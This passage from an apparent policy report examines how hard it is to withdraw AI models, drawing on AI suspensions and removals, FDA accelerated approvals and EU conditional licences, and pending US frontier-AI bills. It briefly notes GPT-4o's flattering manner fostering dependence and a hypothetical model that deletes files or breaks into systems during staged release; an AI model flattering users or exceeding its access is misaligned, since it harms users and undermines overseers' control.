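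A cap on the number of users makes most people wait for a system that turns out to be good, and a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. The number of users is only a rough guide to how hard a system is to withdraw. Withdrawing a system from fifty air traffic controllers who can no longer work without it may be harder than withdrawing one from a million people who use it to write birthday messages. An agency can keep withdrawal easy by maintaining the old way of working alongside the new one, but then it has to pay for both.

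In practice officials do not know *S*, and most of their estimates of it come from people who want to keep the system. Nobody can check those estimates until somebody stops using the system.

### Five kinds of access

| What people have | Who can end it | How quickly | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's systems | The developer | Within hours | The developer's copy, and whatever users saved |
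| A model inside another firm's product | The firm that sells the product | Weeks or months | The product, usually with a different model |
| Use within the developer | The developer | Within hours, but outsiders can hardly check | The model, unless the developer deletes it |
| An open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) already on users' machines | Each person who has a copy | Perhaps never completely | Every copy that its holder keeps |
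| Knowledge or code already produced | Whoever has the code; nobody, for knowledge | Code in months, knowledge never | Anything people have learned or passed on |

Hosted access is the easiest to end, even for a very popular model. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American AI company Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government feared that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

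Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" but complied the same day. Its other models stayed available, which must have made the shutdown much easier to bear. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. According to Tom's Hardware, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safety filter to block one technique. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

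The pause lasted 18 days and ended with a technical fix. A government trying to shut down such a model permanently would probably have met much more resistance. The shutdown also affected users the order did not cover, because Anthropic could not separate them from the users it had to exclude. Any permission that covers only certain users has this problem unless the developer knows who they are.

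People can also get around national blocks on a hosted service. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used more tools to bypass the block.

Removing a model from another firm's product takes longer, because the firm has to replace it and test the result. Customers may not know the model is there. For example, a company may buy software from a supplier that uses a second supplier's service, which sends some of its requests to the model.

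After customers lose access to a model, the developer's staff can still use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. The June order covered some of this internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not apply to American staff. A regulator can go further and order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. To enforce such an order, the regulator needs a way to find out whether copies remain.

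Code that a model has written will still run after the model is withdrawn. If the model has helped someone find a weakness in a bank's software, they will still know about it after losing access. Other developers may also have trained their own models on its answers. For harms of this kind, an end date limits only what people can still obtain, so it does the most good if it comes early.

### The order to remove Claude

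In July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and its Claude model became the first to run on classified military networks. The two sides fell out early in 2026 over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in those ways, but insisted on access for "all lawful purposes".

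On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it "no more than six months" to continue its services, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The withdrawal came from a dispute over terms, and nobody had found that Claude had done harm. It tested how quickly a very large organisation can remove an AI model it relies on.

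Most civilian agencies had to stop using Claude immediately. The Pentagon got six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms, as PBS reported. The government therefore allowed the most time where a fault or a hostile supplier would have done the most harm, because stopping there was also the most disruptive.

#### Civilian agencies

Within days, agencies including the Treasury, NASA and the government's personnel office told FedScoop that they had stopped using Claude or planned to. At the Department of Health and Human Services, thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. "People lost their chats", an agency leader said in a report that Spiegelstuff (2026) reposts, and some lost code too. The leader thought staff could find equivalent tools but called the episode a waste of government resources. A few weeks' notice would have avoided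 much of this loss.

The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its internal chatbot with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. After the switch, the chatbot's data stopped at May 2024, according to an internal document reported by TechRadar.

On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the government-wide order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, then restored Anthropic's products to its catalogue and its own chat tool (GSA). In August Lin ruled that the government was free to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against the company (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). She also noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

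#### The Pentagon's moving deadline

The six months grew to seven.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo gives the department 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo starts the 180 days again | 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September, for those contractors |

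These dates come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Lin's ruling of 26 March may explain the second memo, which no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Some of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

The March memo also allowed units to keep Claude beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit had to show that the work was critical to national security and that no alternative existed, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten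 Davies, could approve an exception.

The United States went to war with Iran the day after the ban, and the military kept using Claude. The military used it mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out what mattered. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. The department was therefore relying on Claude in a war while calling it an unacceptable risk in its own systems. The six-month phase-out allowed this, so commanders did not need an exception.

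#### How hard it was to stop

Military users interviewed by Reuters in March were pessimistic about the work ahead (Air Force Times, 2026). Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the two sides would settle.

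Contractors also had to find where they used Claude before they could remove it. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked them to report by 1 August every use of Anthropic's products or services in their systems. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies rely on one another so much that even making this list could be difficult.

The move off Anthropic's tools went faster than the March estimates suggested. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, in a case under a different law from the one in Lin's case (Defense News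 (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (2026), *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

Michael had a strong incentive to describe the change as a success. He said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but in March a contractor had called Claude "the best" and complained about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. There is also no good estimate of the working time lost. Even so, a department with an enormous number of systems seems to have removed a deeply embedded model in a little over seven months, during a war. People who use a system probably tend to overestimate how hard it would be to give up, as some did here before a firm order from the top forced the change.

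However, the Pentagon still uses AI in Maven, where other companies' models have replaced Claude and do similar work. In the simple model's terms, the stopping cost was moderate because a competitor could supply most of the benefit. It would have been far higher if the Pentagon had ended AI analysis of intelligence altogether, and nothing in the phase-out suggests that the department could have done that in seven months.

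Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. With several suppliers, it can more easily drop any one of them, which would be useful if a model turned out to be unsafe. But a department that can switch between more models is less likely to go back to working without any.

The phase-out also removed a supplier that had insisted on limits. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the military use their tools for any lawful purpose, although OpenAI was seeking exclusions similar to Anthropic's for classified work. Withdrawing one company's permission can therefore leave the technology less restricted.

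### GPT-4o leaves twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the standard model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without warning. Many users were upset. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its warm, flattering manner and described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. He later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

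OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the remaining dependence look smaller than it was. Free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so the share among people who could choose it was higher, and 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users was still several hundred thousand people. But most people had clearly moved on. Six months with both models available had made GPT-4o easier to withdraw than it would have been in an abrupt switch.

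Evidence of harm had also grown by then. Several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, and the company denied liability. The people most attached to a chatbot may be those it is harming most, and they will also be among the loudest opponents of its removal. If officials measured the harm of withdrawing a product by the number and strength of complaints, they would be most reluctant to withdraw products that foster dependence.

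No law required OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, and the company saved money by running fewer old models, so a regulator would probably find it harder to withdraw a product that the developer wants to keep. The retirement was also incomplete, because outside developers could still build GPT-4o into their own apps after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

### When a successor arrives first

If a regulator had approved GPT-4o for three years in May 2024, the approval would have expired in May 2027, 15 months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Officials at the review would have had three years of evidence about a model that few people still used, while hundreds of millions were using its successors.

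If the permission covers one named model, the developer can let it lapse and apply for the next. The evidence then starts again from almost nothing, although the new model may well share training data, methods and weaknesses with the old one. If the permission covers a service such as ChatGPT, the developer can put a far more capable model into it without applying. The permission's scope would then expand with no change to its wording or end date.

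Users who can move to something better lose very little by giving up the old model, so its permission may well expire without opposition, like the stopgap laws that nobody needed to renew. The State Department's move to GPT-4.1 was a harder case because staff got an older model, but they still had a chatbot.

### Models that are already downloaded

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, an open-weight model, and took it down almost immediately because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded it and soon put copies back online. Microsoft could remove its own page but not the copies.

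American companies have since come to rely on open-weight models from China because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

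Removing open-weight models is likely to be slow. Anthropic knew which customers were paying for Claude, but nobody has a full list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model. Companies also retrain these models on their own data and rename them, so a buyer may not know where the original came from. If contractors had trouble finding Claude in their systems, they would have even more trouble finding open-weight models.

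Still, the chairs want restrictions now, so they have reason to stress the harm in waiting, and the long estimates for Claude proved too pessimistic. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers could replace it fairly quickly if an equally good and cheap alternative existed. The chairs recommend building up American open models, which would help provide one. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, where the government can refuse to pay anyone who violates the ban.

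The difficulty of withdrawal also protects users. An order cut off Fable's customers in one evening without warning, and the judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A company with its own copy of a model does not have to worry about this, so some companies will want open weights, whatever country they come from.

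An expiry date on an open-weight release would bind the developer and the large companies that a government can inspect. Everyone else would decide whether to delete their own copy. In the simple model, an official compares the benefit with the harm, but a private user with a useful program on a laptop mostly feels the benefit. Officials who want to weigh the harm to other people have to do so before the developer publishes the model.

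## Conditional drug approvals as a model for temporary licences

Drug regulators sometimes grant a conditional licence, which lets a company sell a medicine before anyone knows whether it helps patients. The company must then supply the missing evidence, and the regulator can withdraw the licence if the company does not.

A conditional drug approval is a closer comparison for AI than a counterterrorism power. An expert agency with unelected staff makes the decision. The approval covers only one product, so ending it leaves competing products on sale. The company that profits from the product must also produce the evidence that it works, whereas no one had to prove to Parliament that control orders worked.

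### How accelerated approval works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. It covers drugs for serious conditions, generally where existing treatments are worse or do not exist.

1. The company tests the drug on a substitute measure, such as whether tumours shrink. This gives an answer sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as living longer.
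2. If the drug works on that measure, and the FDA thinks the measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, the agency approves the drug and the company can sell it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial, which usually measures the real benefit directly.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA can grant full approval. If it fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

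The approval has no end date. The company has a deadline for its evidence, but if it misses the deadline and the FDA does nothing, the drug stays on sale. Under a sunset clause, the approval would end unless the FDA renewed it.

The FDA can also withdraw approval for one use of a drug and keep it for another. On 30 September 2026 it withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for lung cancer patients whose disease had worsened during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown longer survival. Zepzelca stayed on the market as part of a maintenance treatment, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026).

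### How many approvals survive

The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by the end of June 2025 (FDA, *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint*, 2025). In a count through December 2025 that excludes vaccines and gene therapies, companies had confirmed the benefit for 60 percent of approved uses, 26 percent still had trials under way, and 14 percent had been withdrawn (Ronnebaum, *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*).

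Cancer drugs have a higher withdrawal rate. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows 167 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. Withdrawals made up 23 percent of the resolved cases.

That share may rise as the remaining trials finish. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that full approval tended to take longer for drugs with a small benefit or safety concerns than for those with a large benefit. A late trial is therefore a warning sign, and late trials are common. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion date.

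Full approval also does not guarantee that a drug has been shown to benefit patients. Some cancer drugs get accelerated approval because they delay tumour growth. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that a third of the drugs that got accelerated approval on this basis between 2013 and 2017, and later got full approval, had not been shown to help patients live longer or better.

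Still, the FDA has become much more willing to end approvals. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis showing that the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2022 whose trial takes six years cannot yet appear in the later average. Manufacturers requested 92 percent of withdrawals, often after the FDA had pressed them to. Formal proceedings are rare, but companies probably give in more readily if they expect to lose them.

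### Makena's twelve years

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In its first trial, with 463 women, 37 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected only 37 percent of the placebo group to give birth early, about the same rate as they later found in the women on Makena.

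The substitute measure for Makena was birth before 37 weeks, and the real aim was healthier babies. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that the measure was not good enough. The agency later accepted it, after new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early had more problems than those born at term, and approved the drug in February 2011.

The confirmatory trial had already begun in 2009. It found almost no difference between Makena and the placebo. About 11 percent of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and 5.4 percent of babies in the Makena group died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2 percent in the placebo group. Removing the drug took another four years.

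| Period | What happened | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to March 2019 | The company ran the confirmatory trial, and its results came three years late | American women became hard to recruit once they could get the drug from a doctor |
| March 2019 to October 2020 | The FDA consulted its advisers and proposed withdrawal | The advisers met after seven months and split 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and the proposal took almost another year |
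| October 2020 to August 2021 | The company asked for a hearing and the FDA agreed | The company got extra time to file its evidence, and the FDA took eight more months to grant the request |
| August 2021 to October 2022 | Both sides prepared for the hearing | They argued over documents and procedure, and the FDA had to assemble a panel |
| October 2022 to April 2023 | The panel voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale, and the FDA withdrew it | The hearing officer wrote a report and both sides had time to respond |

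These dates and votes come mainly from *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) and *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023).

The approval itself partly caused the longest delay. Women who joined the trial might get a placebo, when they could get Makena on prescription outside it. The company recruited 61 percent of the 1,708 participants in Russia and Ukraine, and later argued that the trial had failed because these women were at lower risk than American patients. The FDA looked for a higher-risk group that benefited from the drug and found none.

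The company wanted to keep selling Makena while it ran another trial. In the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), agency staff replied that the trial would probably take at least ten years, and that nobody could run it in the United States while the drug was on sale. The patient representative on the panel said that if Makena were on the market, "I would find a way to get it".

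Makena had also become the standard treatment, and the company gave this as a reason to keep it. FDA staff thought it had probably become standard largely because the agency had approved it. An approval based on weak evidence had helped to produce the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

Several panel members pointed out that the two trials had not proved Makena useless. But the licence depended on evidence, so that uncertainty counted against the company. By contrast, senators treated similarly inconclusive results from France's camera trial as a reason to continue it.

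In March 2023 the company offered to withdraw Makena, but asked for time so that patients could finish their courses and it could use up its stock. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules after a dispute over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 although its advisers had voted against full approval, and three of the advisers resigned. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also shortened the procedure for withdrawing approval, though companies can still appeal.

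The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had proposed its withdrawal before the law passed. Requiring an early start would not have prevented the delay in Makena's trial either, since the trial began more than a year before approval. It might have helped if the company had finished recruiting American women before they could get the drug on prescription.

Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals. Under the old rules, ending Avastin's use in breast cancer took 11 months and withdrawing Makena took 30. Withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven months under the new rules. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the process was only four months shorter than Avastin's.

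The FDA also kept its discretion not to act. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory evidence but still sells the drug. Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, yet the FDA gave it full approval for patients who could still walk. Parents had argued that improvements on other measures, such as the time a child takes to stand up, mattered to them. They may have been right, but a confirmatory trial has little effect on the approval decision if the company can choose a new measure after the trial fails.

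Safety studies can fall behind in the same way, and a deadline for evidence does little if the company can miss it and keep selling. When the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it required a 300-patient study of liver damage and other risks. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

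### Europe's one-year licence

The European Union's version, the conditional marketing authorisation, does have an end date. It lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four requirements:

- The drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
- The company is likely to be able to supply full data later.
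- The drug meets an unmet medical need.
- The benefit of having it now is greater than the risk of selling it while the data are incomplete.

A conditional authorisation sets out "specific obligations", such as finishing a particular trial by a set date. Each year the European Medicines Agency reviews the new data and recommends renewal, non-renewal or a standard authorisation.

The EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, almost half of them in the previous four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. These authorisations often last much longer than a year. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found that by March 2025 fewer than half of the cancer drugs conditionally authorised in those six years had moved to a standard authorisation or left the market. The rest had remained conditional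 for at least two years, and some may have done so for seven or more.

So an annual end date does not by itself produce a quick decision. Renewal can become routine, as it did with control orders, and EU law keeps the old authorisation valid while a renewal application is pending. The agency does sometimes advise against renewal, as it did for Translarna, another drug for muscle-wasting disease, and the blood cancer drug Blenrep, according to Citeline's *Lebrikizumab Among Nine Drugs To Get EMA Nod*. The main advantage over the American system is that the company must report what it has learned every year, and it loses its permission if it does not apply for renewal.

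### Patients who cannot wait

Delaying approval of a good drug also harms people. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, probably with large gains for some and none for others.

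Other patients took drugs that turned out to be no better than standard care. RAPS's *Study* describes research on three cancer drugs that the FDA approved early and later withdrew. While the drugs were on the market, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of them instead of standard care.

This is a strong argument for early approval but a much weaker one against firm evidence deadlines. Suppose a regulator approves ten drugs early, eight good and two useless, and 1,000 new patients a year take each one. If the useless drugs stay on sale for ten years, 20,000 people take them, compared with 6,000 if the regulator removes them after three years. Patients get the eight good drugs equally early in both cases.

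A strict deadline can also force a good drug off the market because its trial is slow. Fewer than 150 Americans are known to have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart. The small company behind Forzinity, a treatment for it, had planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could hardly start the trial before then. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let the company begin enrolling patients in early 2026. In such cases, it makes sense to set a longer deadline at the start and then enforce it.

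### Where AI differs

A drug stays the same after approval. Makena's active ingredient in 2023 was the one researchers had begun testing in 1999, so the results of a trial that took nearly a decade still applied to the drug. An AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or replace it under the same product name within months. A regulator could ask for new evidence after every important change, but the results of a trial as slow as Makena's would always apply to an obsolete product.

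Most of a drug's risks fall on the patient, who can weigh them with a doctor, but some can fall on others. One study found more cancer among people whose mothers had taken Makena's active ingredient during pregnancy, though the FDA treated this only as a possible risk. Many of the people an AI product puts at risk may never use it, such as the targets of a fraud it helps to commit. This also makes the harm harder to measure. A drug trial works because the placebo group does not get the drug. If a model helps criminals, people who don't use it are exposed to the harm too, so comparing users with non-users would miss it.

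Regulators also have no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. In 2006 the FDA's advisers disagreed about how early a birth had to be to count as a substitute measure for the baby's health. They rejected 37 weeks, accepted 35 by 13 votes to 8 and accepted 32 by 20 to 1. But they all knew what the measure stood for, and a later trial could check the baby's health directly. Safety tests for AI models are also substitute measures, but no one can run a confirmatory trial for the worst harms, because that would mean waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

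## Time-limited licences for frontier AI

A time-limited licence would let a developer release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, for a fixed period such as a year, after which the developer would have to earn a renewal or withdraw it. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier models, one of which would require approval before release. Debate about the bills has focused more on who should test a model and who can block it than on how long permission should last.

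### When the law expires instead of the licence

A developer whose licence expires can no longer offer the licensed model, but if the licensing law itself expires, no developer needs a licence. If Congress passed a licensing law with a five-year sunset clause and did not renew it, developers could release any model the day after it expired, including those the regulator had refused. California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras ended in much the same way.

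Delay by the regulator hurts a developer whose licence is about to expire, while delay by Congress helps a developer that opposes licensing altogether.

There is still a reasonable case for an end date on the law. The United States has never licensed AI models by statute, the first attempt will contain mistakes, and Gersen recommended temporary laws for newly recognised risks. But Congress could get most of the benefit of an end date by requiring a full review after three years and leaving the law in force unless Congress votes to change it. With an end date, the safeguards could lapse because of an unrelated quarrel, like the one over Bill Pulte's appointment that ended Section 702.

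In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The end date applied to a restriction on the states, so developers would have lost their protection from those laws if Congress let it expire. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

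### The bills in Congress

On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing their draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). In November Trahan released a revised version that sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI (*Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two more bills followed within weeks. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

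| Bill | Who tests the model | What a developer needs before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards, before internal use as well as release | The commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
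| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |

Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues mention no expiry date for its approvals and no test for renewing them, and they describe no fixed term in the other two bills. An approval without a fixed term would last until an official acted to end it, as the FDA's accelerated approvals do.

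The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires auditors, or independent verification organisations, to have a licence from a new under secretary of commerce. The under secretary must revoke the licence if the organisation loses its independence from the AI industry or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The second condition would be a good one for a model's licence too, since evidence about a model can go out of date just as quickly.

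The same text requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own published safety framework. Like a renewal application, the audit would produce evidence on a fixed date, but no permission for the model would expire then.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Its emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Officials have to make a case against a model to use this power, whereas an expiring licence requires the developer to make the case for keeping the licence. This difference matters a great deal when there is little evidence. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the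 act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to a trial. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in September 2025. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI, and developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part. Within 360 days of the act's passage, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, drawing on the programme's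 findings. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

If the department used its full 90 days, it would have at most about nine months of results when it made its recommendation. That is more than the two months of new experience the French Senate had when it debated extending the camera trial in May 2026. Nine months is still short for a programme that would have to hire staff, write its tests and persuade companies to hand over their models.

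### Licensing by request

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. American policy then moved away from licensing and towards safety frameworks that companies write and publish themselves. It moved back towards licensing in 2026, after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence.

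On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute anyway.

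Within a month, the government had nevertheless influenced how two companies released their models. Developers often release a new model to selected users before everyone else, which is the closest existing practice to a licence with a user cap. In both cases, officials took part in a staged release of this kind.

In Anthropic's case, the restrictions came after release. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, so the company had already reserved Mythos for a smaller group. The government's order on foreign users took both models offline on 12 June. A selected group of American organisations got Mythos back first, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had blocked one way around Fable's safeguards. Somebody could check whether that fix worked, which was not true of most counterterrorism renewals. But checking one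 known technique doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop techniques that nobody has found yet.

The criteria for GPT-5.6 were much less clear. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release the model only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. Outsiders therefore could not know what a model had to achieve to move from selected users to the public.

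OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten weeks after the restricted release. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes it as much more capable and harder to monitor than earlier models. By then, whether to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 was no longer the most important decision about OpenAI's models.

When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that the order would amount to involuntary licensing, and after GPT-5.6 the paper considered its prediction correct. The arrangement has kept growing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.

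A staged release limits how many people depend on a model while officials learn about it. However, it usually starts with large, well-run organisations, which are the least likely to misuse the model. Officials may discover that it deletes files or breaks into systems it should have left alone, but they will learn little about what a criminal could do with it. China's trials were also unrepresentative when officials put them in rich counties. A fairer choice of counties could have corrected that, but nobody would want to include criminals in a staged release, so evaluators would have to pay skilled people to imitate them.

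### What a renewal test would have to measure

At renewal, a regulator could use a standard from the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, protection against catastrophe is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must occur in one of several ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by a model that nobody is supervising.

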